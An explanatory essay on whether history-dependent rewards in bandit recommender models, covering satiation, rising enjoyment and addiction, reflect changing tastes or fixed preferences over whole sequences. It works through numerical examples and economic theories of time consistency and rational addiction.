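# Do history-dependent rewards show changing preferences or fixed preferences over sequences?

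## One reward model and two readings of it

In machine learning and statistics, a multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice. In each round, a system picks one of several options and receives a numerical reward. The options are called arms, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The system does not know in advance what rewards each arm gives, so it has to learn by trying the arms while also collecting as much reward as it can. A policy is a rule that selects the next arm based on past picks and rewards, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over all rounds. Recommender systems fit this model well, with songs, films or news items as the arms and a rating, a click or the minutes a viewer stays as the reward.

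In the classical bandit problem, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so the tenth play of a song is worth as much, on average, as the first. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) starts from two cases where this is wrong. A listener who keeps replaying a song enjoys it less each time, though the enjoyment recovers after a spell of other music, and a diner who had pizza for lunch enjoys it less at dinner. Rewards can also rise with exposure. A newcomer to cryptic crosswords gets little from the first one, but perhaps a good deal from the fortieth. Liu and colleagues list some earlier bandit models in which an arm's reward grows or shrinks with the number of past picks, and others in which it grows with the time since the last pick.

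All of these models have history-dependent rewards, meaning that the reward for choosing an option depends on earlier choices as well as the current one. Under satiation, an option's reward falls as the system repeats it, and often recovers when the system stops choosing it for a while. A rising reward grows as the system chooses the option more often. The state is the summary of the past that the reward depends on, such as a satiation level, a skill level or a frame of mind.

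The listener who is tired of the song may have changed her preferences, or she may have wanted variety all along and never much valued a second play at that point. Liu and colleagues describe satiation both ways within two pages. They fault recommender algorithms for "proceeding as though user preferences were fixed in time", which treats satiation as a change of preference. Then they separate a person's "intrinsic preference" for a product from the sequence of past exposures, and on that wording the preference stays the same while the exposures change. Their algorithm works equally well under either description, since it needs only the rewards.

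### From rewards to a ranking of sequences and back

Let h be a history, the list of arms picked so far, and let ha be that history followed by arm a. The reward for picking a after h is r(h,a).

On the preference-change reading, past choices alter what the person prefers. Her ranking of the same options can differ from one history to another, and r(h,a) is the score of a under the ranking she holds after h.

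On the fixed-preference reading, one unchanging ranking covers whole sequences of consumption. A utility function U represents it by giving a higher number to a sequence that she likes better. A period's reward is then what the present choice adds, given the past:

r(h,a) = U(ha) − U(h).

A second umbrella is worth less to its owner than the first, even though his preferences haven't changed. He values having one umbrella, and a spare adds little.

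Each description can be translated into the other. Given any utility function U over finite sequences, with the empty sequence set at zero, the formula above gives the rewards along the sequence abc as U(a), U(ab) − U(a) and U(abc) − U(ab), which sum to U(abc). Conversely, given any table of rewards, we can define the utility of a sequence as the sum of the rewards along it. Then U(ha) − U(h) equals r(h,a), so the formula recovers the original table. This works however the rewards change along the sequence. With discounting, where round t has weight δ to the power t − 1, we divide each difference by that weight.

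A small case shows how this plays out. Let A and B be songs, with U(A) = 5, U(B) = 4, U(AA) = 7, U(AB) = 9, U(BA) = 9 and U(BB) = 6. The formula gives these rewards:

| Already played | Playing A next pays | Playing B next pays |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2 |

The first A earns a reward of 5, and a second A in a row earns 2. Before any music, A gives one point more than B, but after one play of A, B gives two points more than A. Read row by row, the table seems to show a listener who changed her mind, although the six utilities behind it stay fixed. Both before and after the first song, she ranks AB and BA equal first, then AA, then BB. The second A earns 2 because AA is worth 2 more than A alone.

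On the fixed-preference reading, the rewards of 5 and 2 describe the listener only if she also compares evenings of different lengths, such as stopping after one A and hearing it again. If she ranks only complete evenings of two songs, the totals for AA, AB, BA and BB have a meaning but U(A) = 5 does not. Setting U(A) to zero would change the reward for the first A to 0 and for the second to 7, while every two-song total stayed the same. A ranking of complete sequences therefore fixes the totals but does not determine the round-by-round rewards.

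### Time consistency

Any reward table fits both readings, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere. Economists located it in the theory of choice over time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period to maximise utility as he sees it today. Strotz asked whether the consumer, free to reconsider later, would stick to the plan even if all his expectations came true. In general he would not, because he weights each future moment by its distance from the present, and those weights shift as time passes. He keeps to the plan at every later date only if he discounts the future at a constant rate per unit of time, which Strotz called the harmony case. The importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a consumer who divided his spending between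 the two years in 1956 makes the same division a year later.

A generalisation later in the same article matters most for bandits. The satisfaction of a moment may depend on past consumption in any way, however complicated, and the result still holds, provided that today's date does not enter the formula for satisfaction. A person can therefore endorse a plan from beginning to end even if it includes a song that tires on repetition or a puzzle that improves with practice. The result can fail when the standard of judgment shifts as time passes. Strotz illustrates the difference with a glass of champagne that he will drink next September 26. He may care about it especially because that day is his birthday, and then the weight he gives it stays the same as the day approaches. Or he may care about it more and more simply because it is getting close. On the fixed-preference reading, the low reward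 of a second A is like the birthday, a feature of that place in the sequence that does not change as it gets closer.

Peter Hammond extended the analysis from dates to decision trees in 1976. In the abstract of his article, on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he divides changes of taste into exogenous and endogenous ones and handles both with a choice function defined on the tree. A run of a bandit is such a tree, with a history at every node and an arm on every branch. The condition that separates the two readings is time consistency. It requires that, for every history h and any two continuations x and y of the same length, a person who has lived through h prefers x to y exactly when, at the start, she preferred the whole sequence hx to the whole sequence hy. If she meets this condition, the rankings she holds after different histories are all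 parts of one ranking, and the fixed-preference reading describes her. If the condition fails after even one history, no single ranking of sequences fits all her preferences. Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, make the same distinction using utility functions. They say that tastes have changed when no increasing transformation of the original utility function, with past consumption filled in, yields the later one.

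The condition covers only what can still happen. After A, it constrains how she ranks AA against AB, but not how she ranks BA or BB, which she can no longer have. Someone who spent ten years with rock and then ten with jazz may now think she should have skipped the rock and still be time consistent in this sense. She regrets a choice she can no longer change, but she hasn't abandoned any plan.

The bandit's objective is time consistent by construction. After any history h, the remaining reward from a continuation x is U(hx) − U(h). Since U(h) is now constant, ranking continuations by remaining reward always agrees with ranking whole sequences by total reward. But this doesn't show that the person judges her own sequences by the total the system maximises. An engineer who checks only the algebra could miss this and conclude that the model has captured her preferences.

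### What a record of rewards leaves out

We can learn little from the rewards about whether preferences change or stay fixed over sequences, as an example with two students shows. Here A is a textbook chapter, B is an episode of a television series, and the numbers in the table stay the same. The first student has the utilities given above. At the start, she prefers an evening with a chapter followed by an episode to one with two chapters, and she still does after reading one chapter.

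When asked at the start, the second student values every chapter at 5 and every episode at 4, whatever came before. Two chapters total 10, one of each totals 9 and two episodes total 8, so she wants to read both chapters. After the first she is tired, rates another chapter 2 and an episode 4, and chooses the episode. She may have known from the start that she would feel this way and still wanted to read the second chapter. Her ratings, each taken at the moment of the activity, are the same six numbers as the first student's, but only she fails time consistency after A.

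The students differ in their cross-state evaluations, which are the ratings a person in one state gives to options she receives in another. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models these evaluations with a decision process that has one reward function for each of the person's cognitive states. A cognitive state covers everything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. Each function can score any step, including steps she takes in other states, and two functions may score the same step differently.

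The students' example has three states (nothing yet, after A, after B) and six possible steps (two first picks, and two second picks after each of them), so there are eighteen possible ratings, one for each step as judged from each state. The table holds only six, those in which the student rates a pick from the state in which it arrives. Four of the missing twelve are the ratings that the student at the start would give to the second picks, and a test of time consistency needs exactly those. The first student would give 2, 4, 5 and 2, as in the table, and the second would give 5, 4, 5 and 4. The other eight concern hindsight, and how a student who began with A would judge an evening that began with B. A real log holds fewer ratings still, because one student's evening supplies only two, and a system has to pool many evenings or many people to get even the six.

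A system that maximises the sum of the ratings as they come in is maximising what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, in which each reward is scored by the person's state when it arrives. By this measure, the best evening for either student is one chapter and one episode, for a total of 9. The first student agrees with this choice throughout the evening, while the second agrees once she is tired but would have asked for something else at the start.

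Engineers' standard reply is to include the history in the state. The reward then becomes one fixed function of state and action, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process, and nothing about the person seems to change any more. This is a correct way to compute a good policy, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it leaves open which of the person's evaluations ought to count. The two students support this point, since they share the same table, and that table is already a fixed function of history and arm.

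Donaldson and Selden studied spending over three periods and found that people's choices, like their reports, can fail to show whether their preferences changed. In a version with round numbers in place of their symbols, an agent has 100 to spend at equal prices. Her first-period tastes put weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three periods, and with the utility function they use, she plans to spend 40, 40 and 20. By the second period her tastes have changed to weight periods two and three equally, so she splits the remaining 60 into 30 and 30. An observer sees 40, 30 and 30. An agent with fixed weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would spend the same amounts, and would also match her at any other prices and income. In this example, it makes no difference whether the first agent foresees her change of taste and plans around it. Only an abandoned plan to spend 40 in the second period would reveal the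 change, and her purchases don't record that plan.

Donaldson and Selden conclude that, in general, observed demand can neither confirm nor refute a change of tastes unless one first restricts the preferences that people may have. Their theorem covers preferences under which the share of income that goes to each period does not vary with prices or income. Outside this class, choices can be more revealing. In the general case, according to Hammond's abstract, an agent with changing tastes is likely to be "incoherent", meaning that her choices correspond to no preference relation, whether she naively expects to keep to her plans or foresees the changes. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, later gave sufficient conditions under which the plan of a person with changing tastes fits a single unchanging utility, and derived tests on purchase data. A sufficiently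 rich set of purchases can therefore sometimes rule out a fixed ranking, but a table of rewards never can, because every table adds up to some U.

Better evidence comes from choices about future choices. Suppose that the second student pays at six o'clock for a lock on the television. Her payment shows that at six she disapproves of the choice she expects to make at eight. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) build their theory on such choices between sets of options, as well as choices between single options. If someone prefers a small set to a larger one that contains it, Gul and Pesendorfer infer that she does not expect to choose from the small set when the larger one is available. Such a choice shows how a person in one state evaluates what she would choose in another, without an interview.

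Even so, fixed preferences can explain why the student buys the lock. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a consumer who ties up her money in an asset that she cannot sell early, since otherwise she would spend it. One account gives her two conflicting rankings, with saving favoured early and spending favoured later. On their own account she has one ranking in every period. It puts saving without temptation first, spending second, and saving while the money is within reach last, because resisting is so unpleasant that she would rather spend. The same choices fit both accounts, and Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of choices can distinguish Strotz's kind of conflict from the kind of self-control preferences they use to approximate it. The ranking stays fixed because it now covers the options a person had as well as what she consumed. The student is time inconsistent if her preferences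 cover only sequences of chapters and episodes, but she need not be if they also cover the temptations present at each step. Anyone who claims that a person's preferences stayed fixed therefore has to say what those preferences are about, and each thing added to the list makes the claim easier to defend but less informative.

The choice of reading affects how we judge a person's welfare and a system's influence on her. If she has one ranking of whole sequences, the total reward is her own judgment of the sequence, and a system that raises it serves her by a standard she held from the start. If her ranking changes along the way, the total adds up scores from rankings that may conflict, and somebody has to decide how much each counts. Strotz thought this was as hard as comparing the welfare of different people, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". A system that picks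 her options would then also help shape the rankings that score later options, so it could raise the total either by picking options she already ranks highly or by changing her ranking. Whether changing her ranking is manipulation, education or just good recommendation depends on facts about her, and about what she would have become without the system, that the reward table does not contain.

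## Satiation in a playlist that repeats songs

The rebounding bandit generates its reward table from a simple rule about boredom. Liu and colleagues give each song three numbers. The base reward b is what the listener gets from the song before any repetition. The retention factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, is the share of her satiation that carries over from one round to the next. The third number, λ, is the cost of each unit of satiation. Her satiation with the song in round t is

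s(t) = γ(s(t−1) + u(t−1)),

where u(t−1) is 1 if the system played the song in the previous round and 0 if it did not. Playing the song in round t pays b − λs(t). Every song starts with zero satiation. In the full model, random noise also disturbs the satiation level, and the system has to estimate γ and λ, but the version without noise is enough to show how the rewards behave.

Take b = 3, λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. If the system plays one song four times in a row, satiation goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the rewards are 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. Each further repeat costs a little less than the one before, and the reward never falls below 2. A second song with the same three numbers gives the system some choice:

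| Playlist | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 | 9.875 |
| AABB | 3, 2.5, 3, 2.5 | 11 |
| ABBA | 3, 3, 2.5, 2.875 | 11.375 |
| ABAB | 3, 3, 2.75, 2.75 | 11.5 |

Each total is 12, the value of four fresh plays, minus a penalty for every pair of plays of the same song. The penalty is 0.5 for neighbouring rounds, 0.25 for rounds two apart and 0.125 for rounds three apart. AAAA contains six such pairs, while ABAB contains only two, both two rounds apart.

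### When the best song of the moment is the wrong one

A greedy policy always plays the song with the highest immediate reward. When the songs are identical, this is the one that has rested longest, so the policy plays them in a fixed rotation. Liu and colleagues prove that no plan beats this rotation, however many rounds there are. Each pair of plays of the same song incurs a penalty, which shrinks by ever smaller steps as the gap between the plays grows. The total penalty is therefore a positively weighted sum of the number of same-song pairs in each stretch of consecutive rounds. That number is smallest when the songs share the plays as evenly as possible, and the rotation achieves this in every stretch at once, so it minimises the total penalty.

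The greedy policy can fail once the songs differ. In Liu and colleagues' two-song example, the favourite's base reward is just high enough for it to remain the better immediate choice until the last round, when the two songs tie. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 as before, four rounds, and a base reward of 3 for song A, the favourite, F, has a base reward of 3.875. The greedy policy plays F three times for 3.875, 3.375 and 3.125, then earns 3 in the last round with either song, for a total of 13.375. The playlist FFAF earns 3.875, 3.375, 3 and 3.5, for a total of 13.75. Playing A in the third round loses 0.125 but lets F recover, which gains 0.5 in the fourth.

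In that third round, the listener would enjoy F more, but the better playlist still skips it. If she skips F, an observer might conclude that she no longer likes it as much, although she may be saving it for the end. If she plays F, her preferences over the whole evening may be unchanged, and she may simply have failed to look one round ahead. Her round-by-round choices are therefore weak evidence that her preferences have changed. Liu and colleagues do not expect people to solve large optimisation problems every time they pick music. Even their solver needed 1,610 seconds to find the best complete plan for five songs and thirty rounds, while planning in blocks of at most fifteen rounds took under two seconds and gave about as much reward.

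### The same boredom inside one fixed utility

Baucells and Sarin had already arrived at nearly the same arithmetic from the theory of choice over time. *A Paradox in Time Preference* (1999) starts from a flaw in the usual method, which computes the utility of each period separately and adds up the results. Because of diminishing returns, two pizzas eaten at once are worth less than twice one pizza. Under the usual method, however, a diner who eats the second pizza a moment after the first gets the full value of both, so she could keep gaining by cutting the meal into ever smaller pieces with a pause after each. Baucells and Sarin instead required the value of two helpings to approach the value of one double helping as the pause between them shrinks to nothing. To achieve this, they scored each helping by what it adds on top of the satiation left by earlier ones.

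They published the developed model as *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (2007) and restated it in a working paper of the same year, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*. A person who consumes the amounts x(1), x(2) and so on gets the total utility

U = Σ δ^(t−1) [v(y(t) + x(t)) − v(y(t))], with y(t+1) = γ(y(t) + x(t)).

Here y is the satiation level, δ is the discount factor, and v is a curve that gives the value of a total amount and does not change over time. If x is 1 when the system plays the song and 0 otherwise, y follows the bandit's rule for s exactly. If we also leave out discounting and choose v(z) = 3.5z − 0.5z², a play adds v(y+1) − v(y) = 3 − y, which is the playlist's reward. With several songs, the listener's utility is the sum of a separate U for each song.

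Every reward table adds up to some U, so the existence of this U proves little. Baucells and Sarin add a reason why the rewards fall and recover as they do. If γ were 1, satiation would never wear off. Four plays would then give rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the total of 6 would be v(4), the value of four plays taken together. This is ordinary diminishing value, as with the second umbrella. With γ below 1, some of the satiation wears off, so the listener moves back along the unchanged curve v and can enjoy that part again.

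The wording of these papers does not settle which reading is right. Liu and colleagues write about intrinsic preference, but in their conclusions they describe their subject as the "exposure-dependent evolution of preferences". Baucells and Sarin use one unchanging utility, but they write in their working paper that satiation will "induce changes in preferences". In the abstract of the published version, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (2010), they write that preferences "depend on" the satiation level. These statements are compatible if "preferences" means the ranking of what to have next, which can change while the ranking of whole playlists stays the same.

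### Why a full stomach is not a new taste

A person who has just eaten breakfast does not want another one, but she still wants breakfast tomorrow. Before eating, she would have agreed that a second breakfast straight after the first was a bad idea. Hungry or full, she thinks she should eat when she is hungry, so her rankings are time consistent and the fixed-preference reading describes her well.

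The playlist works the same way if the listener's cross-state evaluations match. For example, both before any music and after the first play, she might value a second play in a row at 2.5 and a play after a long rest at almost 3. Satiation is then one of the circumstances she judges, like the time of day, and she applies the same standard throughout.

Carroll and colleagues take much the same view of the breakfast example in an appendix. They find it reasonable that satiation should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they hold this view loosely, and their formal definition does not guarantee it. They define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method infers about how she would currently evaluate each possible step. If the method has no record of breakfast, it will infer a lower value for food at nine o'clock than at seven, and by that definition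 her reward function has changed. An engineer can avoid this by recording satiation separately, but Carroll and colleagues think it is very hard to separate preferences from everything else that affects a person's feedback, and that engineers may have to accept some confusion between the two. Whether satiation counts as a preference shift matters in practice, because if it does, a penalty on such shifts would penalize a playlist for every song it played.

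Real people do not always give the same answers when hungry and when full. According to Baucells and Sarin, people who underestimate how much their satiation will change buy more food when they are hungry. In the working paper, a big turkey dinner at Thanksgiving also makes people look forward less to turkey at Christmas. Someone who looked forward to the Christmas turkey in early November but dreads it after Thanksgiving dinner seems to have changed her ranking of a distant meal. Baucells and Sarin treat this as a forecasting error. She values turkey on an empty stomach as much as before, but wrongly expects to feel as full in December as she does now. That is plausible for turkey, and an interviewer can check it by asking how much she would like the meal if she were hungry again. If her preferences are fixed, her answer should be the same before and after Thanksgiving dinner.

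### What the ratings after a rest would show

Boredom with a song may be permanent, unlike the loss of appetite after a meal, but Liu and colleagues' rule doesn't allow for this. Since γ is below 1, satiation shrinks by a constant proportion in every round of rest and approaches zero, while the base reward b stays fixed. The rule therefore can't represent a listener who develops a lasting dislike of a song because it now reminds her of a bad month or because she has noticed the lyrics.

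Suppose a different song wears out permanently. Its base reward starts at 3, each play moves it halfway towards 2, and rest does not restore it. Four plays in a row then give rewards of 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, the same as for the rebounding song. Their rewards differ only after a pause. If the system plays other music for three rounds and then returns to the song, the reward is about 2.88 for the rebounding song and about 2.06 for the worn-out one.

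The learning algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose would not detect this difference. In its main version, the system first plays each song many times in a row, takes the first rating as b, and fits γ and λ to the shortfall in the later ratings. It then plans with these estimates without revising them. For the worn-out song, with no noise in the ratings, it would estimate γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 and plan rests that do no good. Liu and colleagues also discuss exploring the songs in a fixed cycle, but then every rest has the same length, and a permanent decline could again fit the ratings. To detect the difference, the system needs ratings of the same song after rests of different lengths.

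The necessary length of those rests depends on what the person consumes. Baucells and Sarin suggested that satiation from a pizza may be gone within a week or less, while past holidays may affect enjoyment of the next one for much longer. With γ = 0.5, three rounds of rest remove seven eighths of the satiation, but with γ = 0.95 they remove only about a seventh. A low rating after a short rest could therefore mean either slow recovery or a lasting loss. If the ratings climb with longer rests and then level off at 2.5, the base has probably dropped by half a point. If they level off above 3, the listener has come to like the song more or was already partly satiated at the first rating.

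A common problem is that the listener is already satiated when she first rates a song, because a song that is new to the system may be familiar to her. If she has heard it on the radio all week and arrives with a satiation of 0.5, she rates the first play 2.5, and the algorithm records 2.5 as the base. After a long break she rates the song 3, so her taste for it appears to have grown, although only her satiation has worn off. *Everything in Moderation*, a later paper on the satiation model, lists the difficulty of eliciting the initial satiation level and its decay rate among the obstacles to using such models.

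The songs a listener hears while another song is rested also matter. Liu and colleagues assume that she tires of each song independently, and they illustrate this limitation with a diner who has eaten too often at one pizzeria and avoids its rival as well. If the system rests a song by playing others from the same album, its rating may stay low because she is tired of the whole album. A failure to rebound is convincing only if the system has also kept similar songs away from her.

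Even a clean result after a rest would not show whether preferences changed or were fixed over sequences all along. Lasting boredom can occur without a change in preferences. A detective story never fully recovers its appeal once the reader knows the ending, but she knew that before she opened it, and she likes detective stories as much as ever. Her ranking of whole sequences always gave a second reading a low value. Recovery does not prove that preferences stayed fixed, either. The student who abandoned her plan to read two chapters could be just as keen on chapters the next morning, even if her preferences had changed when she stopped.

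Before the first play, an interviewer therefore also has to ask the listener how much she would enjoy the song after a month's rest if she heard it fifty times this week. If she predicts 2 and rates it 2 a month later, one ranking covers both moments, even though she has permanently tired of the song. If she predicts 3 and later rates it 2, she has either misjudged how she would react or changed her standard. The interviewer can ask her afterwards which it was, but she would still be answering after the fifty plays.

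Researchers have little data of this kind. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) reports that public datasets for testing recommendation algorithms often contain ratings without the order in which each person received the items. It also notes that earlier bandit models came without evidence on whether preferences evolve during a short bandit experiment. The paper presents a toolkit for such experiments and a study in which people rated comics. Participants who received a fixed sequence or an algorithm's picks gave only enjoyment scores. Such scores, kept in order, can show whether enjoyment falls with repetition and returns after a gap. But to distinguish a tired reader from one whose preferences have changed, the experimenters would also need to ask about upcoming comics.

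## Rising rewards and the case for constant tastes

When a reward rises with repetition, the obvious explanation is that the person's taste has grown. We would ordinarily say that someone who found her first string quartet dull and now goes to a concert every month has come to like chamber music. The economist Alfred Marshall took the same view. He defended the law of diminishing value against the example of good music by saying that the law holds only while a person's tastes stay the same.

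Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, rejected that explanation. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should trace changes in behaviour to prices and incomes instead. Marshall's music lover was one of their test cases.

### Listening as an investment

In Stigler and Becker's account, people do not get utility directly from the goods they buy or the hours they spend. They combine goods, time and skill to produce the things they want, and a music lover produces "music appreciation". Her utility is

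U = U(M, Z),

where M is the amount of appreciation and Z is everything else she produces for herself. This function never changes, but the amount of appreciation she gets from an hour of listening does:

M(j) = M(t(j), S(j)), with S(j) = h(M(j−1), M(j−2), …, E(j)).

Here t(j) is the time she spends on music in period j, and S(j) is her consumption capital, the stock of skill and experience she brings to music. Past appreciation and her education E both build this stock. More capital makes each extra hour more productive. Stigler and Becker call an addiction beneficial if appreciation in every earlier period raises the present stock.

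Her appreciation has a price, although nobody sells it. Stigler and Becker write this "shadow price" as

π(j) = w/MP(j) − A(j),

where w is the hourly wage she gives up, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time that listening now will save her later. If her wage is 20 and an hour yields one unit of appreciation, a unit costs 20 before she subtracts A. Once practice has doubled the yield, it costs 10. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper.

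But she won't necessarily spend more hours on music. If each unit of appreciation takes half as much time as before and she consumes 50 percent more of it, she needs only three quarters of the hours. A listener who consumes three times as much needs 50 percent more hours. A streaming service that judged interest by hours would conclude that the first listener was losing interest and the second was gaining it, though both have fixed preferences and both get more appreciation from music than before.

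An arm with rising rewards is a simple version of this. Suppose utility equals appreciation, each hour of music gives a reward of 1 plus 0.5 for every earlier hour of music, and each hour of television gives 2. Five hours of music give 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which total 10, the same as five hours of television. Over six hours, music gives 13.5 and television gives 12, but a greedy policy always chooses television. Dropping one of the six hours of music would reduce the total by 3.5, with 1 from that hour's base reward and 2.5 from its pairings with the other five. Each pair of hours adds a bonus here, whereas each pair of plays of the same song carried a penalty in the satiating playlist.

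On the fixed-preference reading, a beginner who knows how practice will increase her enjoyment should already prefer six hours of music to six hours of television. But she may accept that she would come to love opera and still not want to become an opera lover. If listening changes how she ranks the remaining hours, her preferences are time-inconsistent, as the second student's were, although the rewards are the same. A beginner may also fail to foresee her own progress. Experimenters can investigate this by asking people for forecasts.

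### Heroin and the reversed sign

Stigler and Becker explain harmful addiction by reversing one sign. The user produces "euphoria" with heroin, and past euphoria lowers the stock of capital that makes the drug effective. If H is euphoria, then

∂S(j)/∂H(j−v) < 0

for every earlier period j − v, and the shadow price becomes w/MP + A, because euphoria now makes later euphoria more expensive. As the price rises, the user consumes less euphoria. Her heroin use may still grow. If the price of euphoria doubles because each dose does half as much, and she cuts her euphoria by only a quarter, she needs one and a half times as much heroin. Stigler and Becker therefore treat growing use as the result of inelastic demand, meaning demand that responds weakly to price, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes demand inelastic.

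Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, kept the fixed utility function but changed the stock. At each moment the person's utility is

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)],

where c is her consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of other goods, and S is a stock of past consumption. Leaving out any spending to build the stock up or run it down, S changes at the rate

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t),

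where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. In discrete rounds, the satiation level of the rebounding bandit is this same stock multiplied by γ, with γ = 1 − δ. Heroin ran the stock down in the 1977 model, while in the 1988 model every use of a good adds to it. A good is harmful if a larger stock lowers the person's utility or earnings.

Becker and Murphy say that a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now raises her later consumption. Two effects compete here. A larger stock can make the next dose more valuable to her, and they write the strength of this pull as α_cS. A larger stock also makes each further addition to it more damaging, which discourages a person who looks ahead. The strength of that effect is −α_SS. With quadratic utility and earnings and an unlimited horizon, past use raises present use if and only if

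(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS,

where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future. Take δ = 0.2, α_cS = 0.6 and −α_SS = 0.4. For a patient person with σ = 0.1, the left side is 0.3, so her past use lowers her present use. For an impatient one with σ = 0.5, it is 0.54, and her past use raises it. Someone who ignores the future altogether is potentially addicted whenever α_cS is positive.

When the pull of past consumption is strong enough, the steady level of consumption becomes unstable. A person who starts just above it consumes more and more, perhaps until she reaches a higher stable level, while a person who starts just below it consumes less and less until she stops. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why many people abstain from cigarettes or cocaine, many consume a lot, and few consume a little. They also show that when the pull is stronger still, a rational addict who quits does so abruptly,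 because tapering off would add to the past consumption that draws her back.

The reward from a harmful good can fall while the reason to choose it grows. For example, let S be the number of past uses of a drug, with no fading over time, and let the reward in each round be 2 − 0.5S for using the drug and −S for abstaining.

| Past uses | Using pays | Abstaining pays | Gain from using |
|---|---|---|---|
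| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Becker and Murphy report that studies of harmful addictions usually find both tolerance, a fall in satisfaction from a given dose, and reinforcement, a rise in later consumption. The rebounding bandit cannot represent the two together, because each song's reward depends only on that song's own history. Its learning algorithm would treat the drug's falling rewards as ordinary satiation and schedule a rest, which is when the user suffers most.

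### Who gains from a ban

Over ten rounds, the totals in this example depend on the plan and on how much weight the user gives to later rounds:

| Plan | All rounds count equally | Each round counts half as much as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Never use | 0 | 0 |
| Use in the last four rounds only | 5 | 0.05 |
| Use in every round | −2.5 | 3.0 |

A user who looks ahead and weighs all rounds equally can get at most 5, by waiting until little time remains for the harm to build up. Becker and Murphy similarly argue that old people are more likely to become addicted, other things equal, because they have fewer years left to suffer the consequences.

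Stigler and Becker conclude from this kind of reasoning that if a person who uses heroin has accurately anticipated the harm, his utility "would be greater than it would be if he were prevented". He could have chosen never to use it, so the plan he chose must be at least as good by his own ranking, and preventing him from using heroin cannot make him better off. By "harmful" they mean only that use lowers the stock, and they add that it does not mean the addict is unwise to consume.

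The conclusion depends heavily on foresight. A user with the same utility function who looks only at the current round will use in all ten, because using always gives the higher immediate reward, and she will end with −2.5. A ban would have left her at 0. Her preferences are just as fixed as those of the user who waits, so constant tastes alone do not show that a ban does harm. Constant tastes and foresight together are still not enough if a person's ranking also covers the temptations she faces. Gul and Pesendorfer's consumer had a single ranking throughout and was better off with some options unavailable.

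The right-hand column of the table raises a different difficulty. Stigler and Becker held that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply no discounting of the future. Becker and Murphy allow any constant discount rate and describe theirs as a "weak concept of rationality". A user who counts each round half as much as the one before will use in every round, knowing the consequences. By her own estimate at the start she gains 3, although her reward is negative in every round from the sixth onwards. Because her discount rate is constant, she never abandons her plan. But the claim that she would lose from a ban depends on the weights she held at the start, and in the tenth round she has good reason to wish that someone had stopped her.

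Critics objected that the theory portrays addicts as happy, when real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because of a divorce, a bereavement or some other misfortune, and that addicts would be "even more unhappy" without the drug. This answers the objection only for addicts who chose with foresight and according to one fixed ranking of their options. Economists need other measures of welfare for people whose tastes change as they consume.

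### What could count against constant tastes

Stigler and Becker wrote that the thesis of constant tastes "does not permit of direct proof" and asked economists to choose between constant and changing tastes by comparing how much each assumption helps them explain. They called their hypothesis "trivial", since it only recommends applying standard economic reasoning as widely as possible, though they also thought it a demanding challenge. This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it gives much weaker support to the conclusion about bans, since an assumption can help predict how much heroin people buy without correctly describing their tastes.

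A deeper objection is that constant tastes can fit any behaviour. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that an economist who sees a person's behaviour change can always look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function. If she finds nothing, she can assume that an unobserved factor changed. Jacobs gives the human capital in Stigler and Becker's model as a prime example of such a factor. This objection is the economic counterpart of the result that every reward table adds up to some utility over sequences.

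Becker and Murphy's article shows how easily the stock can be extended to fit new facts. In their basic equation, everyone who has never smoked has a stock of zero, so the stock cannot explain why only some teenagers take to cigarettes. Becker and Murphy therefore let life events add to it directly. To explain binges, they split it into body weight and "eating capital". They also give two explanations of why a smoker joins a course to quit. In the rival view they describe, two personalities fight for control of an addict, and the non-addicted one uses such courses to restrict the other's choices. A few pages later, their own rational addict attends a smoking clinic to look for an easier way to quit.

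These additions still restrict what can happen. Becker and Murphy's binges occur only if eating capital makes people want to eat more, weight makes them want to eat less, and eating capital fades faster than weight. Part of this is testable, because weight can be measured. Paying for a course that teaches a method of quitting fits both accounts, but paying only to have cigarettes put out of reach, like the student's lock on the television, is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's assumption that people plan consistently over time.

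Defenders also reply that changing tastes are no easier to refute. Jacobs reports Michael and Becker's 1973 argument that, without a developed theory of how preferences form, an economist can explain any observation by saying that preferences changed, and learn nothing from it. Stigler and Becker similarly complain of the "endless degrees of freedom" in tastes, whereas an explanation by prices has to respect the law that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. Jacobs accepts that arbitrary changes of taste explain too much, but thinks economists now have useful models of how preferences form. The reply therefore works against someone who says only that tastes changed, but not against someone who specifies how past consumption changes them and tests that account.

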